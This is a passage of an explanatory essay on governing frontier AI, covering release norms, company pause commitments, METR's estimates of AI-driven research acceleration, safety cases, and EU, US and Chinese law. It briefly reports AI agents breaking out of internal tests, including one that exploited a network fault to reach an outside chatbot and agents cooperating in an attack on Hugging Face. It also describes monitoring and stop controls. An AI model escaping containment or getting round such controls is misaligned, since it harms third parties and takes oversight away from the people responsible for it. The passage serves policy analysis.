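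The delay gave researchers nine months to study the smaller models, but the replica showed how little control one developer has over the timing. This is another case of the unilateralist's curse, in which the least worried group decides when the technology is released. From 2020, OpenAI offered the larger GPT-3 only through its own servers. This made the release reversible but closed the model to outsiders who wanted to examine it.

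Norms for publishing research had a similarly mixed history. In 2020, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, including possible harms. A year later the organisers replaced the statement with checklist questions, which still require authors to consider harm but can be answered quickly.

Staged release has since become normal for the strongest models. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic now give some models to selected partners first. In September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's head of safety systems told reporters that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and the company had to weigh this against unauthorised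 behaviour.

OpenAI now also distinguishes stages before a model's release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and public release, with a safety review before each move. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes the stages in detail. During research, the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it doesn't trust a model's training alone to prevent harm. When staff start using a model, it can reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code, and OpenAI calls this a major change in risk. Public release adds users who want to make the model do harm.

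GPT-2's staged release covered only the last of these steps. The recent break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents happened during internal tests, so a norm about release would not have covered them.

### A promise to stop, and its withdrawal

The companies' main promises concern thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer must have stronger safeguards ready. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three early policies and found that all of them set conditions for halting development if the safeguards were not good enough. The developer writes the policy, runs the tests and decides whether the model has reached a threshold.

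Anthropic's policy included a commitment to pause even if its competitors did not. The company withdrew this commitment in February 2026, arguing that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the most capable models. It kept a narrower commitment to delay development if it both led the race and considered the risk of catastrophe significant, and it promised regular public reports on risk.

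The argument closely follows the race models, in which a careful team loses to a careless rival. But every leading company can make the same argument, and if they all do, none of them stops. If the risk of a setback is high enough that a credible agreement would keep everyone safe, a promise that lapses when rivals carry on gives those rivals little assurance. Neither Anthropic nor its critics know how high that risk is. Anthropic at least withdrew its promise openly, which did less damage to trust in such commitments than quietly reinterpreting it would have done.

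The new condition also has a gap. If two companies are level, neither leads, and neither has to delay.

### Whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold

One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that dramatically accelerates AI research, and it applies if the company either observes or expects the acceleration. The threshold matters for uncontrolled development because a laboratory that uses its models to build their successors is a kind of self-improving system, and faster progress leaves people less time to review each step.

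METR, an outside reviewer, had already questioned how Anthropic assessed this. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR noted that the company's February 2026 risk report relied substantially on evidence the public could not see. METR (2026) found in May that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. A staff survey, for example, had too small a sample and questions that were too coarse. METR also thought the report's argument overlooked the possibility that research could speed up a great deal before AI had fully automated it.

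In August, Anthropic's public risk report described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. METR was allowed to read a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two and described as more likely too high than too low, but that a true factor above two was also called plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public report would have been more informative if it had said "roughly two" instead of "less than two".

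METR then made its own assessment. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the terms. From 12 August to 29 October, METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the work. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. The measure was an index that combines scores from many benchmarks, and METR compared its growth since October 2025 with its growth from March 2024 to October 2025:

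| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If so, the pace without AI's help would have been roughly 1.2 times the old one, instead of 1.9 times. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may have been slower. METR was nevertheless confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the result.

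The public can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. That reason is plausible, and METR kept the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they mattered, but readers still have to trust METR's reading of data they can't see. Public models are a poor substitute for this data. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) points out that including recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, and that the public models alone could support the view that the pace had not changed.

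METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Mowshowitz reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further and wrote that the threshold for dramatic acceleration appeared to have been crossed.

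Five days later, on 10 November, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models. The company and its reviewer therefore ended up largely agreeing on the main point, and the outside pressure may have helped. But METR had no power to make the decision, and because of the change in February, meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop.

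### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI had also committed in its Preparedness Framework to pause development if a model reached the "Critical" level of risk. In cybersecurity, a model at this level can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In August 2026, the company suspected that a model called Astra might reach this level, so it stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks and postponed its largest planned training run. Fortune (2026) reported that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety concerns. OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model met the threshold, and GPT-6 Astra was on sale within ten days. The commitment therefore led to a short pause and stronger safeguards.

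Anthropic did not join the pause, arguing that its safeguards already prevented the behaviour that might make one necessary. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that the company cited its 186-page risk report. The 20% in the headline is OpenAI's figure for the computing power its own monitoring requires. A rival that monitors less could use that computing power for training, the kind of advantage the race models describe.

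The second pause was a response to a failure on 20 September, when an agent in training found a fault in the network settings and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. But according to 日本時事新聞, the job kept running for two and a half hours before staff stopped it. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent barriers.

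OpenAI has since described a central control system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. This improves on relying on each researcher's program to include a stop button, and output also stops if the control system fails. In the September case, however, most of the delay came between noticing the problem and stopping the job, and a faster switch doesn't shorten the time people take to decide. The company's systems now also stop a job automatically when they detect that a model has reached the internet, which addresses this delay more directly.

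Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff in September about the idea of a voluntary pause coordinated with rival laboratories. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, notes that agreement with competitors might be hard to reach. The companies have signed a joint letter, "Pacing the Frontier", but Axios observed in August that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. The two pauses are still evidence against the simplest version of the race argument, that no company ever slows down alone. Each lasted about two weeks or less, so they don't show what would happen if caution meant losing a lead.

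### Safety cases

Thresholds define when a company should worry, but the company also needs a way to establish that its safeguards are good enough. Safety cases are meant to provide one. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

For the refund desk, the top claim might be that the agent can't lose more than fifty pounds a day. The argument would be that every payment goes through a program that enforces this cap and that the agent can't edit. The evidence would include the code, the bank's records and the results of attempts to get round the cap. Writing this down exposes weak points that don't show up in a test score. A reviewer could ask about vouchers, or about a second login to the bank account, and the owner would need an answer.

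On 28 September 2026, during its second pause, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges as models become more capable. Requiring the documents before training continues, and not only before release, suits a learning system because a case written for last month's version may be as out of date as the stored scores that kept an unsafe program in use in the permission experiment.

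The case also needs critical review. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group may examine the decisions at each stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, of 16 November, announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would work on site. The protocols cover conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. These assessors will see far more than an outsider could, but OpenAI invited them voluntarily, and a company that expected a bad verdict could choose not to invite assessors.

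### Scores for kept and broken promises

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test models before release and to protect their parameters from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores what each company had disclosed against a detailed scheme based on these commitments. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and the average was just over half. On protecting parameters, the average was only 17%. Eleven companies scored zero on this, so the other five averaged about 54%.

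A zero, like an empty field in the AI Agent Index, doesn't prove that a safeguard is missing. But the companies made the promise publicly, and a promise that nobody can check does little to reassure competitors or customers. The study recommends that companies disclose how they meet each commitment in a form that others can verify.

A company can also score well by promising little. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) judged the content of twelve companies' safety policies against 65 criteria, based largely on how other dangerous industries manage risk. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Both studies predate the changes of 2026, so they are poor guides to what OpenAI or Anthropic does now.

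### Whether norms reach the unwilling

The usual objection to voluntary norms is that they bind only people who were willing to be careful anyway. Some experimental evidence suggests that they don't change much for those people either. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) gave 63 students and 105 professional developers eleven ethical dilemmas from software work. Telling some participants to consider the Association for Computing Machinery's code had no detectable effect on their decisions. But the dilemmas were hypothetical, with nothing at stake, and the participants had only just been shown the code. A rule that an employer enforces every day could work differently.

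Supporters of norms reply that a norm can spread through institutions more powerful than its authors. Funders are the clearest example. When Veruggio was compiling the EURON roadmap, the European Commission already required every research proposal to include a section on the ethical issues it raised, and reviewed the ethics of sensitive proposals. Even researchers who didn't care about ethics had to write the section to get funding. Conferences and journals have similar power over people who need to publish. Both kinds of pressure work well on universities but much less well on companies, which can raise money from investors and keep their methods secret.

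Employers can go further because they control the tools. OpenAI generally requires staff who use its coding agent to let an automatic reviewer assess risky operations and send them back to the user. The reviewer works even if an employee disagrees with the norm. It protects against careless engineers, but a careless employer can switch it off.

Voluntary norms have the widest reach when they shape later law, and there is good recent evidence that they can. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) encouraged companies to write safety cases voluntarily and suggested that governments could later use them to check compliance with regulation. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* set out how the company's practices match new requirements in California and the European Union. According to OpenAI (2026), it applies relevant parts of the company's voluntary Preparedness Framework, which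 also goes beyond what the law requires. Practices that OpenAI adopted voluntarily had thus become part of how it meets its legal duties. OpenAI has also asked for mandatory national safety rules in the United States and promised to work with other laboratories on a voluntary standard in the meantime.

Companies that write the first version of a norm can shape the law that follows, and they have an incentive to favor duties that they already meet and that smaller competitors can't afford. A norm can also take years to become law, and Eiben and colleagues warn that people who start thinking about such problems only when they arise will probably be too late. Once a norm is law, though, a company can't remove the duty by revising its own policy, which is how Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause.

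The nephew's case shows the limits of the other channels. He has no research grant, publishes no papers and works for his uncle, who wants the refund desk running by this evening. He has probably never heard of any of these codes. Only the law could reach him even if he wants nothing from a funder, an editor or a cautious employer.

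## Laws and proposed laws for systems that keep learning

The law already holds a business responsible for the learning system it uses, at least once something has gone wrong. In 2022 a chatbot on Air Canada's website wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about 800 Canadian dollars. Consumer law, data protection law and the law of negligence all apply to learning systems in much the same way.

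The field is "unregulated" only in the narrower sense that few laws require a developer to get a licence or pass a test before training a model. Most AI-specific rules begin at release, and the few that cover internal use are mostly new. This division suits a product that is finished before it is sold, but it fits badly with an agent that keeps learning after release, or with a research model that breaks into another company's systems before anyone has decided to sell the model.

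### Learning after release in the European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes its most detailed duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those used for hiring or credit decisions. Two of its articles address high-risk systems that keep learning after release.

Article 15 concerns feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. For example, a hiring tool might show managers only the applicants it ranks highly, then learn from whom they interview. It gets no evidence about whether the applicants it hid were any good, so an early bias can reinforce itself. The developer must eliminate this risk or reduce it as far as possible. The refund habit is a similar loop, because the agent's refunds produce the ratings it learns from.

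Under Article 43, a high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements, before it goes on sale. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but changes to a learning system don't count as substantial if the developer determined them in advance and described them in the documents for the first assessment. A vague description, such as "the system will improve with experience", would cover almost any change. For most of the listed uses, the developer carries out the assessment itself.

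Nobody yet knows how well either article works. These duties were to apply from August 2026, but in May negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own safety laws, such as lifts.

A refund desk in Paris would not be high-risk in any case. Its main duty under the Act would be to tell customers that they are talking to a machine.

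An EU directive on product liability, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, may matter more to ordinary developers. It treats software as a product, and courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning when deciding whether it was defective. According to the preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. This is nearly the opposite of Matthias's conclusion that nobody can justly be held responsible for such behaviour. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not the money a shop loses on refunds. It excludes free, open-source software supplied outside a business.

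### Getting updates approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has more experience with planned changes. Since December 2022, the law has explicitly allowed it to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device. The plan describes the changes the maker intends to make, explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the system, and test and release each change, and assesses the benefits and risks. A change that follows the plan needs no new application.

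For example, a plan might cover software that marks suspected bleeding on adults' head scans so that a radiologist reads those scans first. The plan allows the maker to retrain the software for new scanner models. The maker must test each new version on 1,000 scans that were not used to develop it, 200 of which show a bleed. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the share of bleeds found must be at least 90%, and the new version must not raise more false alarms than the current one.

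The maker retrains the software for a new scanner. The new version finds 190 of the 200 bleeds, or 95%, with a confidence interval that starts at about 91%. False alarms fall from 48 to 44. The maker can release this version without asking the FDA again. If it had found only 186 bleeds, or 93%, it would have failed, because the confidence interval would have started at about 89%.

Extending the software to children's scans would fall outside the plan, however well the new version scores, because it would change which patients the device is for. Letting the software send patients home before a radiologist has looked at their scans would also fall outside the plan. Either change would need a fresh review.

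Such a plan can include automatic updates, but the FDA advises makers to keep the modifications few, specific and testable. This advice suits occasional retraining better than an agent that writes a note after every customer. A plan could not list the refund agent's future notes, but it could list what may change (greetings, the order of questions) and what may not (the payment program, the complaints log), and require a weekly test. It would also need a review date. In the permission experiment by Zhang and colleagues, a program kept running because it had passed tests that a rule change had since made obsolete. An approved medical protocol could go out of date in the same way if hospitals began to scan different kinds of patients.

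### Whether the research exemption covers a break-in

The AI Act sets separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and most agents. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then assess and reduce that risk, keep the model secure and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, restrict their sale, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

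The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents are the first test of these powers. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Euronews report that both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but that the Commission's AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Bloomberg then reported on 4 December that formal proceedings could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission said only that it was still assessing the replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

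Whether the Act applies is in dispute. Article 2 exempts models built solely for scientific research, and any research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers conclude that the Commission had no authority over the tests. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

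Each side can find support in the Act's wording. Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful models to assess risks that may stem from a model's development, which is hard to do if the Act doesn't cover development. The exemption also excludes testing "in real world conditions", and the agents did reach the real world. But the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and neither company meant to run one. The Commission's position looks stronger for any model that was already on sale when the company tested it, because the exemption for testing ends at release.

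OpenAI's unreleased research model is the harder case. If the lawyers are right about it, a company could avoid these duties for its most dangerous model by never selling it.

### State laws and California's lawsuit

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers internal use more explicitly. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework that includes the risks of using their models internally. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments, but the act doesn't require them to get approval for anything.

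Developers must also report "critical safety incidents", normally within 15 days, but the definition is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get round controls counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI could have argued that it had nothing to report.

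The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes similar laws in New York and Illinois, which also focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's takes effect in January 2027. *A view from DC*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, puts the states' caps on liability at between $1 million and $3 million. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Anthropic was worth $1.3 trillion when it went public in November. The larger cap is about 0.0002% of that value, so publicity may well deter such a company more than the fine.

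A lawsuit can cost far more. The *Los Angeles Times* reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. OpenAI's account of the warnings it missed could help the state prove that the attack was foreseeable. The company could reply that a few agents probing a network in May gave it no reason to expect hundreds of them to cooperate in an attack. But a court acts after the harm is done, and an anonymous operator like the one behind MJ Rathbun is hard to sue.

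### Three bills in Congress

The United States has no general federal law on frontier AI. The White House has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. Three serious bills would go further, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place.

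The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, is the only one of the three bills with a Republican sponsor. Its measures would also include civil penalties and mandatory incident reports, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would introduce licensing. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three.

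| Bill | Research and training | Internal use | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI | Regulator could limit growth in capabilities or in the inputs to development, and require human oversight | Government evaluators inside the company test models first | Model must meet government standards; Commerce Secretary could block it |
| MONITOR | – | – | Approval required, with independent bodies checking the model |
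| FRONTIER | Developer falls under the July version once it starts training a large enough model | Emergency orders in the July version could suspend a model | Independent checks, but no binding federal safety standards |

A dash means that Hashim and colleagues mention no specific requirement at that stage. FRONTIER's entries in the first two columns come from the July 2026 version, which Trahan has since revised. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office explains whom that version covered, and *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* describes the emergency orders.

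The SAFE AI Act best fits the incidents of 2026, which happened before release and involved no wish to sell the model. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, who now bear the harm themselves. If the final text makes this liability strict, Hugging Face could recover its losses without proving that OpenAI was careless.

The draft's main weakness is its timetable. The emergency powers would start almost at once, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. If Congress passed the draft in March 2027, the evaluators might not arrive until September 2028.

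### China's registration and ethics reviews

China regulates release more tightly and also regulates some research. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public. Providers of services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the government. An earlier regulation gives providers ten working days to update their registration when the registered details change. This requirement allows for changes to algorithms, but an agent that edits its own memory every day could alter its behaviour considerably without changing any of the registered details.

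China's interim measures exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. The EU has a similar exemption. The Chinese measures would therefore not cover a break-in during an internal test, though other Chinese laws on network security would still apply.

In China, research falls under separate rules on ethics in science, which took effect in December 2023. Institutions must review sensitive projects, and outside experts must review the most sensitive ones again, including highly autonomous decision systems for settings that endanger safety or health. A Chinese team building such a system may therefore need approval before it begins, which neither the EU's AI Act nor California's law requires. The categories are broad, but a general-purpose agent that handles refunds probably isn't in any of them. A national framework on AI safety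 published in September 2025 discusses loss of control, but it is voluntary.

### A legal line for self-improvement

Most of these laws measure a model's size by the number of operations used to train it. The July version of the FRONTIER Act counted the original training and any later substantial modification towards its limit of 10²⁶ operations, so a developer couldn't avoid it by training in stages. But new memories, tools and workflows require no training, so the notes that made Shao and colleagues' coding agent less safe would not have counted towards the limit.

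Recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds a more capable successor that can do the same again, is even harder to define in law. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, is developing guidance with companies and researchers. Its *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* reports "broad agreement" that such systems need a new kind of oversight but no consensus on its form. Krystal Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* proposes separating recursive self-improvement from routine AI development and asking which configurations call for stronger safeguards. Examining configurations has an advantage over counting operations, because a small model that can rewrite its own update check may deserve more attention than a large one that can't. But it requires an inspector to look inside the company, whereas the company can report a count of operations on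 a form.

Legislators have begun to try other approaches. The revised FRONTIER Act makes self-improvement a category of catastrophic risk. The SAFE AI Act would let the regulator set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and require "meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues read as a power to ban fully automated AI research. On 7 December, California legislators introduced SB 11, which would impose a moratorium, and SB 27, which would slow development. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists SB 27's main measures: a limit on the share of computing power that may go into AI research, minimum spending on safety and security, a delay before a company may use a new model for AI research, and possibly limits on the speed of progress.

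Regulators can't enforce a limit on how fast models improve unless they can measure the pace. METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic's models were improving varied widely with the method of analysis. If the law had set a limit of 1.5 times the old pace, the company would have been within it by some methods and far over it by others. METR also relied on data that Anthropic could have refused to share. A required delay between finishing a model and using it for research is easier to enforce, since an inspector needs only two dates. The delay gives people time to test a model before it helps to build the next one, though it doesn't limit how capable the next one may be.

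### The case against more rules

Complying with rules costs small groups a larger share of their budget, because even a firm of five needs a lawyer. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, objects in a draft federal statute that differing state rules particularly burden start-ups and open-source communities. The EU's privacy law of 2018, which applies to firms of every size, provides some evidence for the general point. Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after the law took effect, and that the number of new apps fell by half. The study did not weigh this loss against the gain in privacy, and some of the missing apps may have collected data carelessly.

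The thresholds in the frontier laws address the objection. By a common rule of thumb, the number of operations needed for training is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, or pieces of text. Suppose the nephew retrains a model with 8 billion parameters on 10 million tokens of old refund conversations. That takes 6 × 8 × 10⁹ × 10⁷, or about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations. California's limit is about 200 million times higher, so he has no new duties or costs.

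But a threshold that exempts him also leaves his agent unchecked. The thousands of open-weight models with their safeguards removed also go unchecked. Under the Commission's guidelines, somebody who modifies a general-purpose model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, and removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. The main legal pressure on small developers is therefore liability after harm occurs. Liability is a small burden for a careful developer, but a careless one with no money may ignore it.

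Critics also warn that strict rules will drive developers abroad. A company cannot escape a law like the AI Act by moving its laboratory, because the law applies to anyone who puts a model on the EU market, but it can leave that market. In 2024 Meta withheld from the EU a model that handles both images and text, blaming unpredictable regulation. Europeans went without the product, but the research continued where it was. Limits on research itself are easier to avoid by moving, unless they also apply to anyone who wants to sell in the country that sets them. A state that set such limits alone would take a bigger risk than a country with a large market. It might also gain nothing where the danger is low, since Han and colleagues' race model predicts that safety rules can then do more harm than good.

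The best-supported objection is that rules become outdated. The Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from 2021, had no special rules for general-purpose models, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how the EU "scrambled" to add them after chatbots had spread. The EU then postponed the rules for high-risk systems because the standards were late. Congress can move faster than its reputation suggests. *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that seven weeks passed between the discussion draft behind the FRONTIER Act and the bill itself, though a bill is still far from becoming law.

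Supporters of the FRONTIER Act want to keep technical detail out of the statute. The government would license independent organisations to judge whether the largest developers' safety frameworks are adequate, and outside auditors would check that developers follow those frameworks, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act is Congress's best*. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a group that promotes this approach, argues in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that freezing perfect rules in place "won't work" but a competitive market of verifiers will.

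A known danger of competition among verifiers is that companies may choose the most lenient. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested this with factories in Gujarat, India. Normally each factory chose and paid its own pollution auditor, and auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors by lot, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report a violation as compliance, and the factories polluted less. Smoke is easier to measure than the safety of a model, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But any of the three bills could add assignment by lot and payment from a common fund at little expense, and these rules wouldn't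 go out of date when the models change.
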